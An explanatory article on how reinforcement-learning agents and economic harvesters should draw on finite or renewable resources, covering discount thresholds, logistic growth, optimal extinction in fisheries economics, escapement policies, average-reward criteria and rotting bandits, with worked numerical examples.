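# Reinforcement learning when reward runs out: agents that sustain a finite resource instead of maximising what they collect

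## How an agent can use up its own source of reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect reward, a number it receives from its environment after each action. In many problems, the supply of reward does not depend on how much the agent has already collected. A winning move in a game, for example, is worth the same the hundredth time as the first. But when the agent draws on a fishery, a pasture or a battery, whatever it takes today reduces the stock available tomorrow, and the stock refills slowly, by chance, or never. Resource economists, ecologists and AI researchers have all studied when such an agent should hold back.

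Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024), in *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, put a single simulated agent on a pasture holding 500 units of food, which grows by a factor of 1.005 per step. The agent burns 2 units of energy per step and can gather at most 5. At each step it follows either a greedy rule (gather regardless) or a moderate one (gather only when its energy has dropped below 50). A pasture of 500 units grows by 2.5 units a step, slightly more than the agent burns, and an agent that always followed the moderate rule survived without exhausting the pasture. The learning agent chose its actions with a set of small neural networks that evolved during its single lifetime, and its reward was the logarithm of its energy. It quickly settled on gathering all the time, until the food ran out and could not grow back. The agent then tried the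 moderate rule more often, but there was nothing left to gather, and it starved.

With these numbers, an agent gathering 5 units a step brings the pasture below 400 units in fewer than 40 steps, and at 400 units growth only just matches what the agent burns. By about step 140 the pasture is bare. For a long time in between, the agent could still save itself by living on its stored energy while the grass recovered, but it would have to stop gathering while gathering still yielded 5 units a step.

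This agent depleted the pasture without any rivals, unlike in a tragedy of the commons, where each user depletes a shared resource because the others would take whatever it left. It also failed to maximise what it collected, because by dying it lost everything it could have eaten later. Payne and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent knowing only the current step and having an incentive to maximise its immediate reward. It takes a more exact model to determine whether an agent that looked further ahead would have spared the pasture.

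### Writing the pool into the problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

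The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with a discount:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a unit of reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. Without discounting, an endless stream of rewards may have an infinite total, and infinite totals are useless for comparison. For example, an endless stream of 1s and an endless stream of 100s have the same total (*Decision Processes*, a textbook page on artint.info). A common alternative to discounting is the average-reward criterion, which ranks policies by reward per step over the long run.

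When an agent's total reward is finite, its long-run average reward is zero, so average reward cannot rank policies with finite totals (artint.info). For example, if a resource holds 100 units and never refills, the average is zero whether the agent eats everything at once, eats one unit per step or eats nothing. Discounting can distinguish these policies, but only by valuing earlier rewards more than later ones.

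A reward that shrinks as the agent consumes it is consistent with the Markov assumption, provided that the state includes the pool, meaning the reward still available in the environment. *Playing games against nature* (Ermon, Conrad and colleagues, 2012) models the Pacific halibut fishery this way. The state is the stock of fish, the action is the year's harvest, and a reproduction function determines the next year's stock from the fish that remain and chance influences such as water temperature. *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) does the same for robots by adding the remaining electricity or goods to the robot's state.

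The smallest useful model of this kind is a pool of at most 100 units. Write k for the amount in it. At each step the agent takes x units, with x between 0 and k, and receives a reward of x. The remainder grows by a factor A, up to the cap:

k' = min(100, A(k − x))

where k' is the pool at the next step. Suppose that A = 1.5 and the pool is full. If the agent takes 20, the 80 units left would grow to 120, but the cap holds them at 100 and 20 units of growth go to waste. If it takes 60, the remaining 40 grow to 60. If it then takes 60 again, nothing remains, and one and a half times nothing is nothing. Fisheries scientists call the amount left after the harvest the escapement; in these three takes it is 80, 40 and 0.

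The best escapement depends on A and γ. The model rewards only units taken, so the agent gets no reward for keeping the pool full, which may not be what people wanted from it. The model also leaves out hunger, so this agent, unlike the one on the pasture, can survive indefinitely without taking anything. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses the same growth rule, with A = 2 and in one version a cap of 100, for a lake that five language-model agents fish together, but it includes hunger.

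### When the agent cannot see the pool

The same environment looks erratic to an agent that can't observe the pool. For example, an agent might request 60 units at every step and receive whatever is there, up to 60. If A = 1.5 and the pool starts full, it receives 60, then 60, then 0 at every later step. Its action never changed, so it sees no reason for the reward to stop. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrate the general problem with an agent that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and is still waiting. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same action in the same state is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not.

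This undermines learning as well as planning. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state. It is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy if it tries every action in every state often enough, but *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) states that this holds only when transitions and rewards are Markov. The agent also gets no useful warning from its rewards. In the 100-unit pool, it can receive less than it requests only when the pool holds less than that amount, and by then the request has emptied the pool and left nothing to grow.

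Memory can solve this problem. The method in *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) combines the current observation with the state of a small automaton that tracks the relevant history, and the combination is Markov again. For the 100-unit pool, the agent would need to remember only one number, because it can work out k from its own past takes if it knows A and the starting level. If renewal is random, past takes no longer determine k, and the agent has to act on an estimate. This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

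Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied a harvesting agent that perceived several neighbouring stock levels as one. Most of these coarse views led to lower reward than an accurate view, but some helped the agent learn a better policy, and learn it faster. The views that gave the fastest learning all merged stocks of 0 and 1 but kept the distinction between 1 and 2, near the bottom of the range.

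An agent can also use up a resource even when it can see how much is left. The starving agent on the pasture received the current food level as an input at every step, but not how that level had been changing, or its own energy, on which its reward depended. Payne and colleagues therefore treat the task as partially observable. When they let the network see its last 25 observations, single agents often learned to hold back.

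### How the pool refills

Wang and colleagues call a resource non-replenishable if its quantity never rises within an episode, which is one run of the task from start to reset. The 100-unit pool is non-replenishable when A = 1. Drawing on such a pool more slowly makes it last longer but does not increase the total an agent can collect from it.

When renewal is proportional to what is left, as in the pasture and the lake, restraint can raise the total an agent collects, because what it leaves behind grows. The cap of 100 is a rough substitute for the gradual slowdown in real populations, which don't keep a constant growth factor right up to a limit. Ermon and colleagues describe growth as high when the habitat is underused and slower as the animals compete. Barfuss and Mann used the standard logistic version, in which a stock k with capacity C grows by rk(1 − k/C) per step, where r is the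 growth rate. Growth is then largest at half the capacity and falls to zero when the habitat is either full or empty.

A resource that renews in proportion to what remains also cannot recover once it is empty, and this can happen in a single area. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which apples regrow faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. Once players have taken every apple in an area, none grow back there until the game resets, no matter how many remain elsewhere on the map.

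The incentives change when the inflow doesn't depend on the stock, as when rain falls into a tank at the same rate whether the tank is full or dry. With an inflow of b units a step, the rule becomes k' = min(100, k − x + b), and an agent that empties the tank only has to wait for it to refill. Restraint can be wasteful here, since a full tank catches no rain. In other models, a depleted resource recovers over time. The food patches in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (2026) recover this way, so the forager mainly has to decide when to return and to which patch.

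Randomness can affect any pool that refills, such as a growing stock with good and bad years or a tank with wet and dry ones, so it is not really a separate kind of renewal. Modellers can plan for it by averaging over the possible years, given their probabilities. Ermon and colleagues instead maximised what the fishery would earn if the worst possible outcome always occurred, which requires only the range of outcomes, not their probabilities.

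| Renewal | Pool at the next step | If the agent empties the pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | k − x | It stays empty |
| Proportional to what is left | min(100, A(k − x)) | It stays empty |
| Independent inflow | min(100, k − x + b) | It holds b units one step later |
| Random | One of the two rules above, with A or b varying by chance | It recovers only if there is an inflow |

### What there is to sustain

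A "sustaining" agent may sustain the pool, its consumption from the pool, or itself, and researchers have measured all three. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) scores groups of language-model agents by how far, and for how long, a shared energy reserve stays below the level at which it refills fastest. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a trade-off between short-term gain and safer policies that help the agent itself survive. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) covers both the pool and the agents' survival, and dates a group's collapse to the first step at which either the stock falls to a threshold or an agent starves.

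Treating the goals of sustaining the pool and keeping every agent in operation as one is harmless as long as the pool can feed everyone. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, it can't. Each of the five agents needs 7 units a round, 35 in all, and an agent that falls short and has no savings to cover the gap leaves the game permanently. The lake's capacity falls over time to 56. Suppose the lake is full at that level and nobody has savings. If all five agents eat, 21 units remain and double to 42. If they all eat again, 7 remain and double to 14, which is enough for only two agents in the third round. If the group takes only 28 units each round, the remaining 28 double back to 56 and the lake lasts indefinitely, but 28 units feed only four agents, so the fifth is out. Under these conditions, no harvesting strategy alone can both sustain the lake and keep all five agents in operation.

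In that fishery, an agent with no savings leaves the game as soon as it misses a meal. In other environments, an agent can go without consuming and still survive. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, analysed an environment with two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, the agent can choose a risky action, which gives a high reward but may cause collapse, or a cautious action, which gives a lower reward with no risk of collapse. In the degraded state, it gets no reward and has to act cautiously and wait for the environment to recover by chance. They call a policy safe if the environment never leaves the prosperous state. They call it sustainable if the value of every state the agent eventually visits, meaning the discounted average of future rewards, stays above a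 chosen minimum.

Suppose pressing hard yields a reward of 1 and going gently yields 0.5, with a 10% chance of collapse and a 20% chance of recovery per step. An agent that presses hard whenever it can will find the environment prosperous two thirds of the time and average 0.6 per step, more than the 0.5 from going gently. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards and the minimum is 0.3, its policy is both optimal and sustainable by these definitions. Yet the environment is in ruins a third of the time, for five steps at a time on average, and yields no reward during those periods. An agent that had to eat at every step would need stored food to survive them.

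A policy can also be safe but not sustainable. With the minimum set above 0.5, this is true of the gentle policy, because the environment does well but the agent gets too little. Barfuss and colleagues found that optimality, sustainability and safety are independent in their model, since each of the eight possible combinations occurs for some setting of the probabilities and rewards. All eight still occur when the agent gives the distant future full weight, so impatience alone does not explain the conflict.

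## When maximising total reward empties the pool and when it preserves it

### A pool that never refills

If the 100-unit pool never refills (A = 1) and the agent doesn't discount, every schedule that eventually uses up the pool earns the same return, 100. Maximising the return therefore requires the agent to use up the pool eventually, but doesn't determine how quickly.

Any discounting breaks the tie, because a unit taken one step later is worth γ instead of 1 and waiting adds nothing to the pool. So the agent takes all 100 units at the first step, whether γ is 0.999 or 0.7.

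This assumes that the hundredth unit in a step is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that the reward is the logarithm of the amount taken, so that going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from 10 to 20. Now it pays to spread the pool over many steps. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, work out the best schedule from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a pool into the reward the agent takes now and the discounted value of what it leaves:

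V(k) = max over x of [ln x + γV(A(k − x))]

Here V(k) is the best return the agent can get from a pool of k units. The solution has the form V(k) = constant + ln k/(1 − γ). Taking slightly more now adds 1/x per unit, and leaving slightly less costs γ/((1 − γ)(k − x)) per unit. These balance at

x = (1 − γ)k

so the agent takes the same share of the pool at every step. As long as no cap interferes, the share doesn't depend on A. At γ = 0.9 and A = 1, a full pool yields 10 units, then 9, then 8.1, and about 12 units remain after 20 steps. The pool never quite reaches zero, because the logarithm of a take of zero is minus infinity.

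A logarithmic reward still represents a need poorly. An agent that needs 5 units a step and takes exactly that meets its need for 20 steps before the pool runs out. If it followed the logarithmic schedule and couldn't store the surplus, it would take more than it needed for seven steps and then fall short at the eighth, taking 4.8 units while the pool still held 48.

Economists treat a pool without renewal as a mine, which Harold Hotelling analysed in a classic 1931 paper. Ore neither grows nor spoils in the ground, so the owner gains from leaving it there only if its rent, the price minus the cost of extraction, rises. The owner should sell everything now if the rent rises more slowly than the discount rate, and wait if it rises faster. But the price falls sharply when all owners sell at once and rises sharply when they all wait, so the market can settle only where the rent rises at exactly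 the discount rate. This is Hotelling's rule. At γ = 0.9, the rent has to rise by a ninth each step, for example from 9 to 10. Extraction tapers off because buyers take less as the price rises. The size of the deposit affects the starting price but not how fast it rises.

The agent with the logarithmic reward follows the same rule without a market. An extra unit is worth 1/10 to it at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/8.1 at the third, again rising by a ninth each time.

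### What growth changes

Now let A = 1.25, so that whatever the agent leaves grows by a quarter, up to the cap of 100. From a full pool it can take 20 units, leave 80 and find 100 again at the next step. If it does so for ever, its return is

20 + 20γ + 20γ² + … = 20/(1 − γ)

Emptying the full pool gives 100 once. With discount factor γ, taking 20 at every step for ever is worth 20/(1 − γ), which equals 100 at γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 200, twice as much as emptying the pool. At γ = 0.7 it is worth about 67, so an agent that maximises its return empties the pool.

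The switch comes at γ = 1/A because a unit left in the pool becomes A units one step later, which are worth γA now. The agent does better to leave the unit if γA is above 1 and to take it if γA is below 1. With a linear reward, this comparison is the same for every unit, so the agent leaves either nothing or as much as can grow without passing the cap. That maximum is 100/A units, which is 80 when A = 1.25 and about 67 when A = 1.5.

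The cap also gives the patient agent a reason to consume the resource. Tannira and Bettencourt note that if the pool could grow without limit, an agent with a linear reward and γA above 1 would never consume anything, because it would always do better by waiting one more step.

Payne and colleagues' pasture grows by a factor of 1.005 a step, so an agent rewarded for each unit it gathers would spare the grass only if its discount factor were above the threshold of about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, a return-maximising agent would strip the pasture, even though a reward 69 steps away still has half its weight. Looking further ahead would therefore have been enough by itself only if the agent looked very far ahead. Payne and colleagues' agent also risked starving, which gave it another reason to hold back.

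Diminishing returns don't move the threshold either. With a logarithmic reward, γ = 0.7 and A = 1.25, the agent takes 30% of the pool each step, and the remaining 70% grows by a quarter, to 87.5% of the previous level. The pool halves in a little over five steps and is down to 7 units after 20. An agent with a linear reward would have emptied it in one step, so the logarithm slows the depletion a good deal but doesn't prevent it.

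### Waiting while the reward outgrows the discount

Tannira and Bettencourt argue that one rule covers all these cases and many others, from mining to the age at which animals start to breed. Let R be the size of a reward if the agent collects it at time τ, and G the weight that the agent gives to rewards at that time. The agent wants to maximise RG. While R grows at a higher percentage rate than G shrinks, RG is still rising and the agent should wait. It should collect when the two rates become equal.

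Suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward builds up at a constant rate, like water running into an empty tank. The amount doubles between time 1 and time 2 but grows by only 5% between time 20 and time 21. With a discount rate of 5%, the best time to collect is time 20, when growth has slowed to the discount rate. An agent that first reaches the tank at time 25 should collect immediately. The 100-unit pool has no such best time while it is still growing, because it grows by the same percentage at every level below the cap.

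When an agent takes from a pool continuously, it has to choose a whole schedule, and the pool changes according to

dk/dt = h(k) − x

where h(k) is the natural growth of a pool of size k and x is the rate at which the agent takes from it, for a reward of F(x). Suppose the agent skips a small amount now, leaves it in the pool, and takes it later along with whatever it has grown by. On the best schedule, no shift of this kind can change the return to first order, since the agent would otherwise make the shift or its reverse. The condition that follows is

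h'(k) + growth rate of F'(x) = δ

Here h'(k) is the extra growth from having one more unit in the pool, F'(x) is the reward from taking one more unit, and δ is the discount rate, which equals −ln γ per step.

With a linear reward, F'(x) is constant and its growth rate is zero. What remains is h'(k) = δ, which picks out one pool size for the agent to hold. With a curved reward, the take changes gradually:

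(1/x) dx/dt = (h'(k) − δ)/η

where η measures the curvature and equals 1 for the logarithm. Economists call this the Keynes–Ramsey rule and use it to work out how much a country should save. A larger η makes the take change more slowly, but whether the take rises or falls depends only on h'(k) − δ. That is why the logarithmic agent at γ = 0.7 ran its pool down more slowly but in the same direction.

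It also makes an agent's patience hard to infer from its behaviour. An agent with γ = 0.9 and a linear reward empties a pool that grows by 10% a step, where γA is 0.99, and preserves one that grows by 25%. Someone who saw only the first pool might conclude that the agent was short-sighted. As Tannira and Bettencourt point out, an observer cannot distinguish slower growth in the reward from steeper discounting.

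The risk that a task will end early has the same effect as discounting. Reinforcement-learning researchers often interpret γ as the probability that the task continues for another step. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 also faces a 15% chance at each step that the task ends early. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. With A = 1.25, the product falls to 0.96, so the agent now does best by emptying a pool it would have preserved without the added risk.

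An agent may also empty the pool because it needs too much now to save for later. Tannira and Bettencourt show that as an agent's consumption approaches the minimum it needs, saving becomes almost impossible, even though its discount rate hasn't changed. In the 100-unit pool with A = 1.25, an agent that must take 5 units a step can keep a pool of 25 units steady, because the remaining 20 grow back to 25. If the pool starts at 20 units, the agent can take 5 units for seven steps, but only about 1.2 units are left at the eighth. The agent empties the pool as an impatient one would, but no discount factor could have prevented this.

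### Logistic growth and the maximum sustainable yield

With a constant growth factor and a hard cap, a linear reward pushes the agent to one extreme or the other. Under logistic growth, rk(1 − k/C) a year, each extra unit left in the pool adds less growth than the one before, and the best stock usually lies in between. Growth peaks at rC/4, which fisheries scientists call the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a fishery can take every year without running the stock down. With C = 100 and r = 0.25, this is 6.25 units a year, from a stock of 50.

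An agent that discounts doesn't stay there. Under the logistic rule h'(k) = r(1 − 2k/C), and setting this equal to δ gives

k* = (C/2)(1 − δ/r)

Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, call the condition behind this formula the golden rule of fisheries management: invest in the stock until the last unit left in the water yields no more than the discount rate. For C = 100 and r = 0.25, if catching fish costs the same at any stock, it gives these results:

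| Discount rate δ | Best stock k* | Catch per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6.25 |
| 5% | 40 | 6.00 |
| 10% | 30 | 5.25 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.25 |
| 25% or more | 0 | 0 |

At a 5% discount rate, fishing the stock down from 50 to 40 brings in 10 units at once but reduces the yearly catch by 0.25 units from then on, a loss worth 5 units today. Going from 40 to 30 brings in another 10 units but reduces the yearly catch by a further 0.75 units, a loss worth 15 units today, so the owner stops at 40.

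### When extinction maximises profit

The result in the last row of the table was controversial among economists at first. In a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut, Crutchfield and Zellner had concluded that a private sole owner would never push a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. The mathematician Colin Clark disputed this in 1971. As Munro and Sumaila recount, Clark (1973) went further in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and a companion article in *Science*, showing that under special circumstances a rational sole owner could deliberately drive a stock to the brink of extinction. Private ownership had seemed an obvious remedy for overfishing because a sole owner has no rivals, so the result implied that it might carry serious risks.

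The same threshold, γA = 1, applies here. A very small logistic stock grows by a factor of about 1 + r a year, and a discount rate of δ corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + δ), so γA is below 1 whenever δ is above r. Then no stock, however small, grows fast enough to be worth leaving in the water, and the owner does better to sell every fish and invest the money. Clark applied this to the blue whale, whose population grows slowly compared with the return on other assets. An owner has much less reason to fish out a species that can grow by 25% a year than one that can grow by 3%.

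Extinction also requires the last fish to be worth catching. Suppose a unit of fish sells for 1 and costs 20/k to catch from a stock of k, because thinly spread fish are harder to find. Below a stock of 20, catching a fish costs more than it earns, so even an owner who cared only about this season would stop there. A patient owner stops much earlier, since a denser stock also makes every later catch cheaper. At a 5% discount rate, the catching cost raises the best stock from 40 to about 54, above the level of maximum sustainable yield.

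Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, used this point against a model by the economist Vernon Smith, in which the optimal plan always drove a species to extinction if it grew slowly enough. Smith had assumed that each fisherman catches less as more fishermen join in, even when the stock stays the same. In his model, a small enough fleet could therefore make money however few fish were left. Sinn assumed instead that the catch per fisherman depends only on the stock and falls to zero with it. The cost of catching a fish then rises without limit as the stock shrinks, so some of the stock always survives. He accepted that his assumption fits fish scattered across an ocean better than the Peruvian anchovy, which gathers in schools and may stay easy to catch even when few are left. For a species like that, Clark's result can hold.

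Munro and Sumaila give δ > r as the condition for extinction when the cost of catching doesn't depend on the stock and the last fish is still profitable. They add that Clark's own, more rigorous condition was δ > 2r. The higher threshold allows for costs that rise as the stock shrinks but stay below the price.

Elephants, sturgeons and bluefin tunas all supply expensive products. In *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction*, Burgess, Costello and colleagues (2017) point out that people still have an incentive to harvest a declining population if the price rises faster than the cost of harvesting.

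How often real fisheries meet these conditions is still in dispute. In 2007 Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn argued in *Science* that the most profitable stock is in practice larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and that extinction is no threat even at high discount rates. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) lists the populations they analysed: two tunas of the western and central Pacific, and the northern tiger prawn and orange roughy of Australia. Four populations are few for such a general claim, and Clark and his colleagues answered it in 2010. The exchange turned on how the catch depends on fishing effort E and on the stock:

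catch = qE^α k^β

where q is a constant. If α + β is greater than 1, the cost per fish of taking a given fraction of the stock rises without limit as the stock shrinks, and Clark showed that extinction is then never optimal at any discount rate. If α + β is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton's group had itself estimated a sum of exactly 1 for one of its fisheries. So in that fishery, nothing about the way boats catch fish rules extinction out.

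The 100-unit pool is an extreme case of this, because the last unit takes the agent no more effort to collect than the first. Many simulated environments share this feature, so they lack the rising effort that protects scattered fish as their numbers fall.

These calculations count only the fish that the owner sells. Munro and Sumaila note that adding a value for the species' continued existence can lead a public manager to catch less, even when catching costs never rise, though private owners have little reason to include it. Whether an emptied pool counts as a failure depends on the agent's purpose, which can't be determined from the return alone.

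### A level below which the pool cannot recover

Some populations collapse once they become too small, for example because the animals can't find mates. Patience protects such a pool less reliably. Suppose that the 100-unit pool needs at least 20 units left in it to survive, and that only the part above 20 grows:

k' = min(100, 20 + 1.25(k − x − 20))

The same agent, with the same discount factor, can preserve the pool or empty it depending on the starting level. Suppose the pool dies out if the agent leaves fewer than 20 units, reward is linear and γ = 0.9. From a full pool, the agent can take 16 units at every step for ever, which is worth 160, against 100 for emptying it, so it preserves the pool. If it starts with 21 units, only one unit is growing, and the agent has to wait 19 steps before it can take anything worth having. Waiting is then worth about 20.2 units today, less than the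 21 it can take at once, so it empties the pool. With 22 units it would wait, because waiting would be worth 28.

Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that this happens at any discount rate. The closer a stock starts to the threshold, the longer it takes to grow to any given size, without limit. Discounting can therefore make the value of waiting arbitrarily small, while the profit from fishing the stock out stays roughly the same. If the agent is more patient, extinction is the most profitable choice from a narrower range of starting levels, but the range never disappears. The proof corrects an earlier one by Lewis and Schmalensee, and it covers the case where catching costs become infinite as the stock approaches zero. It requires that catching some of the animals below the threshold is profitable. High fixed costs can therefore save the stock by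 making it unprofitable to fish below the threshold.

The starting level can matter even without a threshold. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser studied benefits that are a nonlinear function of the harvest. They found that when the interest rate exceeded the growth potential of the species, extinction was optimal only from small initial stocks. Cropper later reached the same conclusion in a model where a larger stock also makes each harvest more valuable. In that model, a stock that starts large enough can settle at a level where the owner keeps harvesting. A high starting level doesn't protect the pool with a constant growth factor, because taking from it is equally easy at every level.

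A threshold is more dangerous when users compete for the resource. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, found that when anyone may exploit a resource, extinction depends entirely on how the minimum viable population compares with the smallest population worth exploiting. Users have no reason to leave anything for later, so they keep going until the next animal isn't worth catching. If the population can't survive at that level, it dies out. Cropper remarks that open access might bring a stock close to its threshold. A single owner who then took over and maximised profit might drive it to extinction.

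### Constant escapement and closed seasons

When the reward is linear and there is no penalty for starting a harvest, an agent that starts with k units and leaves z earns k − z now, and everything afterwards depends only on z. The best z is therefore the same for every k that is at least as large. The agent takes whatever exceeds z and leaves the pool alone when it holds less. Fisheries scientists call this a constant-escapement policy. If the pool grows from z to h(z) in one step, the best escapement z satisfies γh'(z) = 1 wherever growth slows smoothly.

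In the original 100-unit pool with A = 1.25 and γ = 0.9, the escapement is 80. Suppose the pool has fallen to 40. The agent takes nothing for four steps while the pool grows to 50, 62.5, 78 and then almost 98. It then takes about 18 units, and 20 at every step after that. This schedule is worth about 130 from the start, compared with 40 for emptying the pool immediately.

For a fishery, the same rule means closing it completely whenever the stock is below target. Munro and Sumaila concede that this is draconian. The rule is this severe because the reward is linear, which makes a year with no catch no worse than slightly smaller catches over many years. With a logarithmic reward, a year with no catch would be infinitely bad, so the agent would keep fishing lightly while the stock recovered.

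Fixed costs have the opposite effect and favour long closures and large harvests. Suppose that each harvest from the 100-unit pool reduces the agent's reward by 5 units, however much it takes. Taking 20 at every step is then worth 15/(1 − 0.9) = 150. If the agent harvests every second step instead, it can leave 64 units, let them grow to 80 and then 100, and take 36, which is worth 31/(1 − 0.81), or about 163. Harvesting every third step is worth slightly less, about 162. The agent therefore does best by harvesting every second step, although the pool could support a harvest at every step.

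The (S, s) policy comes from research on when a shop should reorder stock. The agent harvests only if the pool is above s, and then reduces it to a lower level, S. The gap between the two levels makes each harvest large enough to cover its fixed cost. Constant escapement is the special case where S equals s. Ermon and colleagues proved that an (S, s) policy is optimal for the worst-case version of the problem, provided that leaving more fish never leads to a smaller stock later, that growth slows as the stock increases, and that catching costs fall only moderately as fish become more plentiful.

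Ermon and colleagues then applied it to the Pacific halibut in Area 3A, in the Gulf of Alaska, using records of stock, catch and fishing effort from 1975 to 2007. In their fitted model, a sparse stock grows by about 39% a year in normal conditions. This is far above the 5% discount rate, so according to the threshold, a maximising owner would preserve the stock. A pound of halibut sells for $4.30, and each year with fishing carries a fixed cost of $5 million for expenses such as vessel repairs, licences and insurance. Chance multiplies the number of young fish joining the stock by a factor of 0.89 to 1.06. This treatment of good and bad years comes from W. J. Reed's 1979 work on optimal escapement, but Reed maximised an expected value, whereas Ermon and colleagues planned for the worst case.

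In the first year, the optimal policy allows fishing only if the stock is above about 177 million pounds, and the fleet then fishes it down to 133 million. The stock in 1975 was about 91 million pounds, so the policy starts by closing the fishery. If these two levels stayed the same and growth was always at its worst, the closure would last about five years, and after that the fleet would fish roughly every third year. Ermon and colleagues say this would be acceptable in practice only if different areas took turns, so that the total catch stayed steady.

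In the model, the policy earns a discounted $905 million over 33 years. The fishery's actual harvest rates earn $707 million, and taking a constant 12.8% of the stock every year, the historical average, earns $652 million. Ermon and colleagues put the policy's advantage over both at about 35%, but their figures work out at 28% over the historical rates and 39% over the constant share. The comparison favours the policy because it uses the fitted model and assumes the worst growth every year, the conditions the policy was designed for. It shows how much the timing of harvests can be worth, but not what the real fishery would have earned.

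Less than 8% of the $905 million comes from a very large catch in the final year, when fish left in the water no longer add to the total. An agent with a known last step has this incentive to harvest heavily at the end whatever the values of A and γ, and fixed-length episodes create it in reinforcement learning. When Ermon and colleagues instead had the policy plan 33 years ahead at every step, so that the end never came closer, it still closed the fishery periodically and earned $874 million.

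### Averaging instead of discounting

The average-reward criterion has no discount factor, so the threshold at γA = 1 disappears. With A = 1.25, taking 20 units every step gives a long-run average reward of 20, while emptying the pool gives 0. An agent that maximises its long-run average therefore preserves any pool that grows, however slowly. Under logistic growth, it holds the stock at the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In the example where catching costs depend on the stock, it holds 60 units, the level that gives the largest yearly profit.

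This can require a lot of patience. If A = 1.001, the agent passes up 100 units now to collect about 0.1 a step, and it needs about a thousand steps to make up the difference. The delay doesn't affect the average, because nothing that happens in a finite stretch of time does. Waiting another thousand steps before the first take wouldn't change the average either.

In *Long-Term Average Impulse and Singular Control of a Growth Model*, Helmes, Stockbridge and Zhu (2026) model a manager who earns money from harvests and also receives a continuous payment for the standing stock, such as carbon credits for a forest. Any policy that harvests only a finite number of times has the same long-run average reward as never harvesting. The manager could cut down much of the forest once, sell the timber and let the trees grow back, and the sale would not change the average. Helmes and colleagues relate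 their solution to a finer criterion, overtaking optimality, which compares running totals. A policy meets this criterion if, against each alternative, its total eventually becomes at least as large and stays so. A one-off sale can therefore still decide between policies with the same long-run average.

Their model also assumes that the resource can't die out naturally. Without such an assumption, the long-run average reward may not rank policies at all. If a pool has even a 1% chance of permanent collapse at every step, whatever the agent does, it will almost surely collapse eventually, and every policy then has an average of zero. Discounting still ranks the policies in that case, but it also makes the risk of collapse a reason to take more now.

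## Several pools that recover at different speeds

An agent with a single pool must stop collecting to let it recover. If it has a second pool, it can collect from that one while the first recovers, but it then has to decide when to leave a pool and when to return.

Suppose source one refills by 1 unit per step, up to 5, and the agent empties it at each use. Source two always yields 0.5 units. The agent can use only one source per step. If it always uses source one, it averages 1 unit per step. If it uses source one every fifth step and source two in between, it averages (5 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 1.4.

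| Source one used every | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| step | 1.00 |
| 2nd step | 1.25 |
| 3rd step | 1.33 |
| 4th step | 1.38 |
| 5th step | 1.40 |
| 6th step | 1.25 |

An agent that always takes the larger immediate reward stays in the first row. One step after each use, source one holds 1 unit and source two offers 0.5, so the agent takes the 1 unit and faces the same choice again. If it used source two instead, it would collect the 0.5, which is available only at that step, and source one would hold 2 units at the next. Each visit to source one means giving up 0.5 from source two, so until source one is full, the agent does better by visiting it less often and taking more each time. Once source one is full, further inflow is wasted, so waiting until the sixth step is too long.

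This takes little patience, because waiting one step gives the agent 0.5 and then 2, instead of 1 and then 1, which is better at any discount factor γ above 0.5. A single pool that grew by a factor of A was worth sparing only if γA was above 1, so a slow-growing pool required a γ close to 1.

### Payoffs that fall with use

Researchers study choices of this kind as multi-armed bandit problems, named after slot machines. The agent has several actions, called arms, and pulls one at each step. Each arm gives a random reward whose average the agent doesn't know. In the classical problem these averages never change, so the best policy is to pull the arm with the highest average every time, but the agent has to use some pulls to find out which arm that is. Its regret is the reward the best policy would collect with full information minus the reward the agent collects. If regret grows more slowly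 than the number of steps T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

In *Rotting Bandits*, Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) let each arm's average payoff fall with the number of times the agent has pulled it. One of their examples is an advertisement that loses its effect as the same user sees it repeatedly. Each arm is like a pool that never refills.

When each pull lowers an arm's reward and resting doesn't restore it, an agent that knows the rewards provably can't do better than the greedy policy, which always pulls the arm with the highest current reward. Suppose arm A gives rewards of 10, 6 and 2 on successive pulls, and arm B gives 7, 5 and 3. In four steps, the greedy agent collects 10, 7, 6 and 5, the four largest rewards available, so no other policy could collect more.

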